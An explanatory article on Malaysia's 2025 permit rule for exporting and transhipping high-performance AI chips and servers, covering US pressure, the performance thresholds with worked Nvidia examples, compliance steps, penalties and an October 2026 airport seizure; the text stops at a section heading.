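# Malaysia's permit rule for US-origin AI chips and the October 2026 seizure at Kuala Lumpur airport

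## What is the permit rule, and why did Malaysia introduce it?

Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips is an export control that took effect on 14 July 2025. It applies to high-performance processors of US origin, and to servers that contain them, when they leave Malaysia or pass through it on the way to another country. The shipper must notify the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) at least 30 days beforehand, and the ministry decides whether the shipment may go and whether it needs a permit. MITI issued the rule under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 (STA), Malaysia's law on trade in goods with military or weapons uses.

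The rule became more widely known after 15 October 2026, when customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport seized 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that allegedly had no permit. The investigation was still open when the case was last in the news. The Associated Press, in a story Fortune ran as *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), said Malaysia had introduced the permit requirement under American pressure, to stop chips from being rerouted to China. MITI gave different reasons when it announced the rule, so this account of Malaysia's motive needs some care.

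### AI servers and the American controls

An AI server is a data-centre computer that holds several processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), along with memory, network links and cooling. The processors carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Developers train AI models on thousands of these servers wired together, then run the models on the same kind of machine. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant maker of the processors. Buyers generally want a working machine, so the chips often cross borders inside servers. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), the legal text of the rule, therefore covers computers and assemblies that contain a controlled chip as well as the bare chip.

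By mid-2025 the United States had in effect banned the sale of Nvidia's advanced AI processors to China. A Bloomberg story in Free Malaysia Today, *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), traces the restrictions to 2022. Washington later tightened them several times, and in 2023 it extended controls to more than 40 other countries, partly because of smuggling. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations have justified the policy on grounds of national security and potential military use, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US move to lift AI chip export curbs ‘good news’ for Malaysia* (2025). The Diplomat's *Malaysia to Tighten Chip Controls After Pressure From US, Report Says* (2025) describes the Biden administration's policy as an attempt to "hamstring" Chinese progress in AI. A GPU that trains a chatbot can do military work just as well, so American officials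 control the chips by performance and destination and do not rely only on what a buyer says they are for.

Malaysia was not among those 40-odd countries. An American supplier could usually ship a server to Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but anyone sending the same server on to China needed one.

That second restriction exists because American export law still applies to goods after they leave the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, states in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* that the regulations cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located". They also cover certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, which matters here because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced processors. Whether a shipment covered by the regulations needs a licence depends on the item,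 the destination and the recipient.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia buys a server and then sells it to a firm in Shenzhen. The shipment to Shenzhen is a "reexport", which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. It needs an American licence even though no American takes part and the server doesn't pass through the United States. Sending the server through another country doesn't avoid the requirement, because a later paragraph of the same section, which CustomsMobile reproduces, treats a reexport that passes through other countries as a reexport to the final destination. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS has also required a licence since November 2023 for advanced chips going to firms with headquarters or an ultimate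 parent in China, wherever the firms themselves are.

Diversion through Malaysia was already illegal under American law before Malaysia introduced its permit rule. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. But Malaysian officials, rather than American ones, inspect outbound cargo at Malaysian airports, and in early 2025 Malaysia's list of controlled goods did not include AI chips.

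### The Strategic Trade Act and the officials who apply it

Parliament passed the STA in 2010 to meet a United Nations resolution that obliges member states to control goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, including ordinary commercial goods that also have military uses. According to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, a summary from a Malaysian business association, the law was published on 10 June 2010 and took effect on 1 April 2011, and Malaysia was the second country in ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional bloc, to have an export control law.

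The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*, which became the Act, divides goods into two classes. "Strategic items" are on a list that the minister publishes, and nobody may export them or move them through Malaysia without a permit. "Unlisted items" are not on the list but might serve a "restricted activity", meaning work that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such work. MITI put AI chips under section 12, which covers unlisted items. Lawyers call this sort of provision a catch-all control because it applies based on what the shipper knows or suspects about how the goods will be used.

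The minister who heads MITI is responsible for the STA and appoints a public officer as Strategic Trade Controller. The Controller issues permits and directives, and the Controller's office within the ministry is called the Strategic Trade Secretariat (STS). Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, a shipper emails the STS an assessment form describing the chip, the end user and the route, and the STS emails back to say whether the shipment needs a permit.

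The Royal Malaysian Customs Department, rather than any of these officials, inspects the cargo itself. The bill lists customs officers first among the "authorized officers" who enforce the Act, ahead of the police, the maritime enforcement agency and the communications commission, and allows them to search and seize without a warrant. The STS judges shipments from the documents their owners send, so customs has to find any shipment that was never reported to the STS. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes a June 2026 press conference at which the department displayed pallets from a seizure of 72 server units.

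### Export, transit, transhipment and re-export

News stories use these words loosely, but the STA defines three of them precisely. A shipper's obligations start at a different moment under each definition.

To *export* an item is to take it out of Malaysia by land, sea or air, or to put it on any form of transport for that purpose. An item can therefore count as exported while the aircraft is still at the gate. The definition applies wherever the item came from and however long it has been in the country.

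The term *tranship* is narrower. It means to remove items from the conveyance that brought them into Malaysia and place them on the same or another conveyance to take them out, under a through bill of lading, a through airway bill or a through manifest. These documents cover the whole journey from origin to final destination. A crate that flies from Taipei to Dubai on one airway bill and changes planes in Kuala Lumpur is transhipped. If the airway bill ends at a Malaysian company, and that company later books a new flight for the crate, the departure is an export. MITI gives the same definition in its description of the Act.

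*Bringing in transit* means bringing items into Malaysia from any country when they are due to leave again, on the same conveyance or a different one, "whether or not such items are landed or transhipped". Cargo that stays in the hold during a stopover therefore counts. The bill makes one exception, for a foreign conveyance that merely passes through Malaysia in accordance with international law, as a container ship might in the Strait of Malacca. Transit overlaps heavily with transhipment, since goods that change planes in Malaysia have also been brought into the country on their way elsewhere. The bill regulates the act of bringing items in, so a shipper who needs a permit needs it before the goods arrive.

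Reporters and customs officials tend to use the word *re-export* for AI servers, but the STA does not define it. In everyday use it means sending goods on to another country after they have arrived from abroad. Malaysian law treats such a movement as an export, a transhipment or a transit, depending on the paperwork. American law gives the term its own meaning, as the Shenzhen example showed, so the same flight can require permission from both governments.

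Much of this traffic goes through a *free commercial zone*, such as the cargo area at Kuala Lumpur airport, where traders can hold goods and send them on without formally entering them into the domestic market. Under MITI's guideline, the directive applies in these zones and in free industrial zones, their manufacturing counterpart, even to goods that never enter the Malaysian market. The ministry also tells companies to treat a shipment to such a zone with no clear onward destination as a warning sign.

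### From the Diffusion Rule to the tariff talks

In the first half of 2025, the United States was concerned about how many chips Malaysia should be able to buy and where those chips went after they arrived.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 13 January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, limited the quantity of advanced AI chips that could be exported. It required a licence for shipments to anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced effectively no restriction. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred. All other countries could buy within limits. Each year, a single buyer in this middle group could receive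 computing power equivalent to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, by the White House's estimate, before the ordinary licence requirement applied. Large cloud companies from the allied countries could gain trusted status, but had to keep less than 7% of their total AI computing power in any one middle-group country. Other companies could apply for approval to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027.

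Malaysia was in the middle tier. According to Bernama's *Malaysia’s AI Data Centre Development To Be Impacted By Recent US Restrictions* (2025), deputy trade minister Liew Chin Tong acknowledged in February that the country's AI data centres would face difficulties, though its data-centre sector as a whole would not. The limits never took practical effect. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau criticised the rule for downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement without describing one. This gave Malaysia a reprieve of unknown length, and how it handled chips might well affect what came next.

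The other concern, that chips shipped to Malaysia might be diverted, had become public in March. Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 24 March that Washington wanted Malaysia to "monitor every shipment that comes to Malaysia when it involves Nvidia chips". He said the Americans wanted servers to reach the data centres they were meant for and "not suddenly move to another ship". The Star's *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations, monitor chip movements* (2025) quotes him at the most length. Fortune reported that he had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules around data centres. It linked the American concern to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose efficient models had surprised the industry that winter, and to a fraud case in neighbouring Singapore over the true destination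 of AI servers.

Tariffs became a third factor in April, when President Trump announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods. Chips entered the trade negotiations almost immediately. Malaysia moved first, proposing a technology safeguard agreement on 11 April to reassure the Americans, as reported in Bernama's *Malaysia Proposes Tech Safeguard Agreement To The US To Protect Supply Chains*. After Zafrul met the US commerce secretary and trade representative in Washington on 24 April, MITI (2025) listed "strengthening technological safeguards and security" among four areas open to negotiation. Shortly before formal talks began in May, the minister described four American demands, and The Vibes' *Govt to aim for zero tariffs for exports into the U.S* lists "protecting American technology" as one of them. He also said that the US wanted Malaysia to deal with transhipment offences, and that this was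 why MITI had taken over issuing certificates of origin. That demand probably had more to do with goods entering the United States under a false Malaysian label than with chips leaving for China, so it is weak evidence about the chip rule.

On 4 July, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, to keep China from obtaining the chips through intermediaries there. The draft would accompany the formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule. Companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries could keep shipping without a licence for a few months after the rule was published, and there would be exemptions for the chip-packaging plants on which many semiconductor firms depend. The story, as Free Malaysia Today carried it, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who cautioned that the rule could still change.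 The Commerce Department did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The story is good evidence only that officials were considering such a rule that summer.

Trump also wrote to Malaysia's king and prime minister, setting the tariff at 25% from 1 August. By the second week of July, Malaysia faced a tariff deadline less than three weeks away and a reported threat to its chip supply.

### The announcement of 14 July 2025

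On 14 July, MITI announced in a one-page statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), that all exports, transhipments and transits of such chips now required a Strategic Trade Permit, "effective immediately". It cited section 12 of the STA and that section's 30-day notice requirement. The statement and a directive issued the same day do not fully agree on whether every shipment needs a permit, and the difference affects shippers.

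The ministry said the measure would close "regulatory gaps" while officials reviewed whether to add the chips to the Strategic Items List, the STA's list of permanently controlled goods. It also said companies in Malaysia should respect the international obligations that apply to them to avoid "secondary sanctions", which are penalties that one country imposes on foreign businesses for dealing with a third country. It added that Malaysia wanted to preserve a secure, transparent and rules-based trading environment and would not tolerate misuse of its jurisdiction for illicit trade. The statement does not mention China, the tariff talks or any American request, although its title includes "US origin".

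Elsewhere, MITI's guideline gives a reason closer to the wording of the STA, which is to control chips with potential military applications or uses in weapons of mass destruction. When Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure in July 2026, it relied on the security exception in the trade rules and on UN Security Council Resolution 1540, the basis for the STA, according to WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). These documents reveal little about motive, because a government that restricts exports needs a legal ground, and section 12 is available only for goods that might serve a restricted activity.

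### American pressure or Malaysian interest?

The most direct evidence for American pressure comes from Malaysia's trade minister, who described Washington's request in March and promised tighter regulation in the same interview. The timing also suggests American pressure. The STA had been in force since 2011 and the American chip controls had existed since 2022, yet Malaysia had not restricted AI chips. It revised the Strategic Items List with effect from 2 June 2025, the latest amendment noted in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*, without adding the chips. Six weeks later the ministry used the catch-all provision as a stopgap. The notable events in those six weeks were the reported American draft and the tariff letter.

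Industry players and analysts in Kuala Lumpur saw the rule as a concession to Washington ahead of the August deadline, according to *Malaysia to Tighten Domestic Oversight of US Chip Movements* (Lu, 2025). The Malaysian investment bank MIDF hoped it would "placate the US" in negotiations over whatever replaced the Diffusion Rule, TechNode Global reported. A week after the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Seeks 20% US Levy But Resists EVs, Ownership Demands* (2025) cited people familiar with the tariff talks, who said Malaysia had made progress on American concerns about chip smuggling but was still resisting demands on electric vehicles and foreign ownership. The rule's design is also consistent with this view, because an applicant for a Malaysian permit has to attach a re-export licence from the country of origin, which for most of these chips is the United States.

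Even so, none of this shows that Washington asked for a permit rule. In March, Zafrul described a US request to monitor chips arriving in Malaysia and make sure they reached the right data centre, whereas the rule controls chips leaving the country. Malaysia gave the Americans something related to their request that placed very little burden on its own industry.

Malaysia had its own interest in the rule. Companies such as Oracle were investing heavily in Malaysian data centres in 2025, and chip imports had surged. A permit for outgoing chips does not burden a company that imports servers and keeps them, as Oh Ei Sun of the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia told Bernama that week. A US licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia would have burdened those companies. On 15 July Zafrul said that compliance with international standards was crucial to avoiding secondary sanctions and protecting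 the country's economic interests. When a member of parliament later asked how the government would secure AI chips for local data centres from both the United States and China, the minister gave the permit rule as one of his answers in a written reply, Bernama reported.

At the same press conference on 15 July, Zafrul said that his ministry had so far found no evidence of chip smuggling. According to The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling, says Tengku Zafrul* (2025), he suggested that Malaysia's rapid growth as a data-centre location had itself "raised some red flags". If he meant it, Malaysia was responding to suspicion, above all from the US, rather than to smuggling that its own investigators had uncovered.

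The two explanations are therefore hard to separate. Malaysia had a strong interest of its own in the rule, but much of that interest lay in avoiding US sanctions on its companies, a US licence requirement on its chip supply and a higher US tariff. American pressure better explains why the rule arrived in July 2025, when Malaysia could have made one years earlier, while Malaysian interest better explains why it controls chips leaving the country and lets data centres import them freely.

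## Which chips and servers does the rule cover?

Annex I of the directive controls chips by performance and names no models. A chip is controlled if it is very fast, or if it is fairly fast and packs that speed into a small area of silicon. A shipper checks this with two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which the shipper can calculate from the maker's specifications without testing the chip.

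### Total processing performance

TPP measures how fast a chip can do the operation that dominates AI work, which is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Engineers call this a multiply-accumulate, and MITI's annex writes it as D = A × B + C. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations when it advertises speed. Datasheet figures in TOPS or teraflops (both trillions of operations per second) normally include that doubling, so a shipper multiplies the datasheet figure by the bit length.

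The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. In the annex's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's number formats give different totals, the highest total counts.

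The formula uses the highest speed the maker claims in its literature, however hard the owner runs the chip. But the annex counts only "dense" operations. Many AI chips can skip some of the zeros in specially arranged data, a technique called sparsity. Nvidia often advertises the speed with sparsity, which is usually double the dense speed. Using that figure in the formula overstates the TPP by the same factor.

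### Performance density

If the rule limited only TPP, a buyer could get around it by installing a larger number of smaller chips. The annex therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and are used in nearly all advanced processors, count towards the area. The memory stacked beside the processor doesn't count.

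Density is harder to check than TPP because sales datasheets often leave out the die area. Under MITI's guideline, a company that can't tell whether its product meets the specification should submit the assessment form.

### The four tests and the exception

Category 3U090 covers the chips themselves. A chip falls into it by meeting any one of four tests:

- **a.1:** TPP of 4,800 or more, at any density.
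- **a.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 5.92 or more.
- **b.1:** TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92.
- **b.2:** TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

The directive attaches the same duties to all four, so for a data-centre chip they can be combined into a single scale. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside the category. A chip with a TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400 is covered if its density is at least 3.2, and one from 2,400 up to 4,800 is covered if its density is at least 1.6. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is always covered.

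The rule makes an exception for chips that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. Lawyers at Wong & Partners, a Malaysian firm quoted in W.Media's *Malaysia’s chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* (2025), called this a potential safe harbour for lower-performance chips and those in consumer devices. A chip designed or marketed for data centres doesn't qualify, even if a buyer wants it for a desktop.

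### Worked examples

The table applies the tests to eight Nvidia products. The speeds are Nvidia's published peak dense rates for 8-bit operations, in trillions per second, and the die areas are the commonly published figures. Nvidia has released less about the H20, so that row relies on figures widely reported in the trade press. All results are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
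| A100 (data centre, 2020) | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | Covered: meets a.1 and a.2 |
| H100 SXM and H200 (data centre) | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | Covered: meets a.1 and a.2 |
| B200 (data centre, Blackwell generation) | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | Not needed | Covered: meets a.1 |
| L4 (small data-centre card) | 242 × 8 = 1,936 | 1,936 ÷ 294 = 6.6 | Covered: meets a.2 |
| H20 (data centre, made for China) | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | Not covered: misses all four |
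| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 × 8 = 5,288 | 5,288 ÷ 609 = 8.7 | Covered: meets a.1 and a.2, too fast for the exception |
| RTX 4080 (gaming) | 390 × 8 = 3,120 | 3,120 ÷ 379 = 8.2 | Not covered: meets a.2, but the exception applies |

The A100, an old chip by 2026, exceeds the 4,800 threshold by only 4%. The B200's score is more than seven times the threshold. All current top-end data-centre processors are far above it, so the density tests matter mainly for older, smaller or deliberately slowed chips.

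The H20 is one of the slowed chips. Nvidia designed it to stay under the American limits by running a large H100-type die at a fraction of its potential speed, which keeps the density down to 2.9. It would have met test b.1 if its TPP were just 32 points higher.

The rule covers Nvidia's L4 but not the much faster RTX 4080, because Nvidia sells the L4 for data centres, while the 4080 falls under the exception for consumer products. That exception stops at 4,800, so the rule also covers the RTX 4090, a consumer card that is about 10% over the limit.

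These results don't change when Washington allows a sale. In July 2025, after news that the United States was lifting its ban on H20 sales to China, Wong & Partners told W.Media that the Malaysian directive still stood. The H20 falls below the thresholds anyway, but the lawyers' point applies to the H200. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that his administration would allow sales of that chip, which is still more than three times over Malaysia's limit.

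### Servers and the remaining categories

Category 4U090 extends the rule to computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain at least one controlled chip. It therefore covers a server with eight controlled GPUs, the circuit board that carries them, and a plug-in card with just one. The formula adds up the processing units on each chip but does not add chips together, so a server or rack full of processors that each fail the tests, such as H20s, is not covered, however powerful it is as a whole. A server shipped without its GPUs is also outside 4U090 unless something else in it qualifies, but the GPUs would need to be checked separately.

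Read literally, 4U090 covers a gaming desktop with an RTX 4090. It may also cover one with an RTX 4080, even though the card alone is exempt. The exemption is written for 3U090, but 4U090 covers a computer if its chip "meets or exceeds the limit" in 3U090, and the 4080 exceeds the numerical limit in test a.2. American regulators fixed this problem in their own list by adding a note that an exempt chip doesn't count when classifying the computer that contains it. Malaysia's annex has no such note. MITI seems very unlikely to intend to control ordinary gaming PCs, but exporters may want to ask.

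The other seven codes cover products that belong to some other category of controlled goods and also reach the chip thresholds. Malaysia's numbering follows the American list closely:

| Malaysian code | American code | Type of product |
|---|---|---|
| 3U090 | 3A090.a and .b | AI chips |
| 3A001.u | 3A001.z | Other controlled electronic components |
| 4U090 | 4A090 | Computers and assemblies with AI chips |
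| 4A003.u | 4A003.z | High-performance digital computers |
| 4A004.u | 4A004.z | Systolic array, neural and optical computers |
| 4A005.u | 4A005.z | Systems for intrusion software |
| 5A002.u | 5A002.z | Encryption and other information security products |
| 5A004.u | 5A004.z | Products for defeating information security |
| 5U992 | 5A992.z | Mass-market encryption products |

The list includes encryption because a server or chip that encrypts data can fall into both an information security category and a computer category.

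Several of these codes may add little in Malaysia. Code 3A001.u, for instance, covers goods "described in 3A001" of the Strategic Items List that also meet the chip thresholds. But everything on that list already needs a permit, according to *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The .z paragraphs serve a clearer purpose in the American system. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced them to replace a vague reference to any other listed item that met the chip limits, and they apply a particular set of licence requirements to those items. MITI probably copied the structure along with the numbers.

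### How closely the annex follows the American list

The four tests, including their numbers, are the same as those BIS adopted in October 2023, as are the formula, the worked example of 600 and 300 trillion operations, and the data-centre exception. MITI's annex even repeats a misprint from the American text, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints in full. Both versions contain an instruction to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", presumably meaning "in a manual or brochure".

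This makes classification easier for a shipper who already has a US Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for an item on the American list. If Nvidia has classified a chip as 3A090.a, it meets 3U090.a, and nobody in Malaysia has to find out its die area. A server classified as 4A090 likewise falls under 4U090. MITI tells companies to use the manufacturer's specifications and ECCN as a reference, and its assessment form lists both among the attachments. A permit application must also include the manufacturer's classification.

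An American classification is still only evidence. It is for the Malaysian authorities to decide what falls under Malaysian law, and the lists differ in places:

- The American list has a further paragraph, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors depend on. The Malaysian annex has nothing equivalent, so memory shipped separately is outside it.
- The American controls extend to related software and technology. Annex I covers only chips and equipment.
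- In the United States, a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more may qualify for a licence exception. The Malaysian directive has no lighter track of this kind, so the RTX 4090 is in the same position as the H100.
- American rules presume that certain advanced chips leaving a factory or packaging plant are 3A090.a data-centre chips until the company shows otherwise. Malaysia has no such presumption.

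A product classified outside 3A090 and its related codes is usually outside Annex I too, but the catch-all control in section 12 can still apply to it. Baker McKenzie also advises exporters to check the Strategic Items List separately.

MITI copied the American numbers into its own annex instead of referring to the American list, so if the US changes its thresholds, Malaysia's will stay the same until MITI amends them. The two sets had not visibly diverged by mid-2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) amended 3A090 in April, but only to move a deadline for chip designers. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) still used the same categories in June.

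### The version of 8 December 2025

MITI updated the directive on 8 December 2025, apparently without changing what it covers. The updated text keeps its original date of 14 July and contains no list of amendments. It has the same nine codes that the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim listed in August in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), and the same data-centre exception that Wong & Partners described three days after the rule began.

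The directive now divides 4U090 into two paragraphs, one for computers with chips that meet the "a" tests and one for those with chips that meet the "b" tests. This split may date from the update. MITI's guideline covers both groups in a single paragraph, so the split adds no servers. It may correct a mismatch, since a note after that paragraph refers to "4U090.a and 4U090.b" although the guideline has no 4U090.b.

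### Does the chip have to be American?

The directive contains no origin requirement, although MITI announced the rule as covering chips "of US origin" and most news coverage has described it that way. The directive doesn't mention the United States, and every test in Annex I concerns performance. Baker McKenzie, Rahmat Lim and Wong & Partners all noticed the discrepancy and read the directive as independent of origin. Malaysia's 2026 notification to the WTO also describes the goods only as advanced AI chips.

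On that reading, the rule covers an AI processor designed by a Chinese company such as Huawei if the chip meets the thresholds. The lawyers' reading is stronger because the directive is the legal instrument and the announcement is a press statement. Wong & Partners added that the STA normally works this way, with controls that depend on the item, its use and its user.

The assessment form still has a space for the chip's origin and a checklist entry for a US re-export licence "if applicable". MITI's announcement also suggests that American chips are its priority, so shippers of Chinese processors might face less scrutiny in practice, but they can't count on it.

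A performance test is also easier to apply than an origin test would be. An Nvidia processor may have been designed in California, made in Taiwan and built into a server somewhere else, and MITI's announcement doesn't explain which of those places would count as its origin. Its TPP is the same wherever it was made. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that officials had not identified the maker of the chips in the 30 servers seized in October 2026. To show that Annex I covers those servers, prosecutors would need to establish the chips' performance but not their origin.

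## What must a shipper do, and does every shipment need a permit?

MITI expects a shipper to send the Strategic Trade Secretariat (STS) an assessment form at least 30 days before any controlled chip or server leaves Malaysia or passes through it. The law may not require the form every time. Section 12 of the STA requires notice only when a shipper knows, has reason to believe or has heard from the authorities that the goods may be used for a restricted activity, meaning one connected with weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers at two firms think an ordinary commercial shipment may not require notice.

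### A lawful shipment, step by step

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, has replaced four servers that each hold eight Nvidia H100 processors. A hospital group in Dubai wants to buy the old servers to train models on medical scans. The company plans to ship them by air on 1 September.

The company first classifies the goods. The H100 is far above the thresholds in Annex I, so the servers fall under code 4U090. Under MITI's guideline, a product clearly below the thresholds goes through the normal export process.

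Before filling in the form, the company should check its buyer. MITI lists four warning signs:

- a large transaction with a new or unknown company
- a shell company as the buyer
- an unusually high number of chips for a data centre, with no clear purpose
- goods going to a free zone with no clear onward destination

The ministry suggests "know your customer" checks, like the identity checks that banks run on new clients. The company should also look up the hospital group on Malaysia's own lists of restricted and prohibited end users. The *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* requires a special permit to send any goods, even unlisted ones, to a restricted end user, and bans sending them to a prohibited one. An established hospital group that buys 32 chips for a purpose it can explain should pass these checks.

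The AI Chip Assessment (AICA) form is about two pages long. The company enters its own details, then the chip model, manufacturer, country of origin, number of units and category code. It gives the end user's name and address, what the chips are for, whether the user is a military or defence body, and whether anyone has sanctioned or "flagged" that user. It also enters the airports, final destination, dates, carrier and any airway bill number, and ticks export, transit or transhipment. The Johor company ticks export because its servers have been in use in Malaysia and are leaving on a new airway bill. It attaches the US classification number, the datasheets and, "if applicable", the US re-export licence. A company officer then signs a declaration that everything is true and accurate.

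The form has no space to name the end user's owners or any reseller between the applicant and the end user. Both matter for diversion, and the American licence rules depend partly on where a firm's ultimate parent is. The STS would have to get this information from the supporting documents or by asking. The form also has no box about weapons of mass destruction, although the legal duty to notify depends on them.

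The company must email the form by 2 August, 30 days before the flight. Cargo in transit needs earlier planning, because the 30 days should be counted back from its arrival in Malaysia. Thirty days is a long time in air freight, where a forwarder may hear of a consignment only days ahead. Routing the servers through the free commercial zone at Kuala Lumpur airport doesn't avoid the requirement, since MITI applies the directive there too.

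### The decision, the permit and the American licence

Under section 12, the STS can refuse the shipment, allow it, or allow it on condition that the company obtains a permit. It emails its decision. The 30-day requirement binds only the shipper, and neither the bill nor the guideline sets a deadline for the STS or treats a lack of reply as consent. In MITI's *Announcements* (2025), a running page of STS notices, the STS promised in May 2025 to process applications connected with its updated list of controlled goods within five working days, but it made no such promise for AICA forms.

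If the STS asks for a permit, MITI's directive requires the company to include the manufacturer's export control classification and a re-export licence from the country of origin in its application. The bill also required an end-use statement, which sets out how the buyer will use the goods, but a 2017 amendment relaxed this. Yusof (2017), then Strategic Trade Controller, explained in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall* that applicants for transit and transhipment permits who don't own the goods could provide purchase orders, invoices or airway bills instead. The STS may ask for further documents, and it treats the application as withdrawn if they don't arrive in time. It can attach conditions to a permit and must give reasons for a refusal. The secretariat issues such permits routinely, and by Yusof's count had issued 16,154 by late November 2017.

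The re-export licence is likely to be the hardest document to get. In 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to 40-odd countries, including the United Arab Emirates, so the Johor company needs permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before it can complete its Malaysian application. If BIS refuses, the company can't complete the application, and Malaysia enforces the US decision without having to make its own decision about Dubai.

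A sale to a Japanese hospital would ordinarily need no licence under American rules, yet the directive makes no exception for such sales. The words "if applicable" on the AICA form suggest that MITI accepts an application without a licence when the country of origin doesn't require one. An exporter of Chinese-made chips would also have to rely on that wording.

A company that ships often can apply for a permit covering several shipments, but only if it has an Internal Compliance Programme, a set of MITI-approved in-house procedures for complying with the STA. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a briefing on proposed changes to the STA, a "multiple-use" permit covers repeated exports to one country and a "bulk" permit covers exports to several countries. Both last two years. MITI has proposed replacing them with a single three-year Global Permit. For AI chips, MITI decides case by case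 whether to grant permits for multiple shipments.

The Johor company's freight forwarder has good reason to check the STS's email before it books the flight, because MITI addressed the directive to forwarders and other intermediaries as well as exporters. In September 2025 the STS invited forwarders to a workshop it ran with the US State Department's export control programme, and told them that the directive "introduces a legal liability" for them. Since 2017, companies that only provide transport have not had to register as brokers under the STA, but that exemption doesn't cover the duty to notify.

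### Penalties

MITI's guideline gives these maximum penalties for failing to comply with section 12(1), the duty to notify:

| State of mind | Individual | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional, or with knowledge | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | Fine of RM20 million |
| Unintentional, or without knowledge | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both | Fine of RM10 million |

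The bill set these figures as minimums. Parliament made them maximums in 2017 after businesses complained that the penalties were too harsh (Conventus Law, 2017). A court can also bar an offender from holding STA permits, even for life.

Regulations in force since June 2022 let an officer offer to settle, or "compound", certain offences out of court for a payment, with the Public Prosecutor's written consent. According to MITI's *STA2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022), the payment can be up to half the maximum fine, or RM2.5 million for an individual and RM5 million for a company. The section 12 offence can be compounded only in its lesser form, committed without intent or knowledge.

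These sums are large for a small trading company but not for the trade in AI servers. Customs valued the chips it seized in June 2026 at RM52.9 million, The Straits Times reported. The highest fine for a company would have been less than two-fifths of that. Prison and the loss of the goods are probably the stronger deterrents.

"Without knowledge" in the penalty table refers to knowledge that the export was unlawful, not knowledge about weapons. Under the bill, the heavier penalty applies to a person who intended to export unlawfully without a permit or knew that doing so was unlawful. Whether the person knew how the goods would be used is a separate question, which determines whether they had a duty to notify. A shipper could knowingly break the permit rules without knowing who would use the chips.

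### Three versions of the rule

MITI published three documents on 14 July 2025, each giving shippers a different version of the rule.

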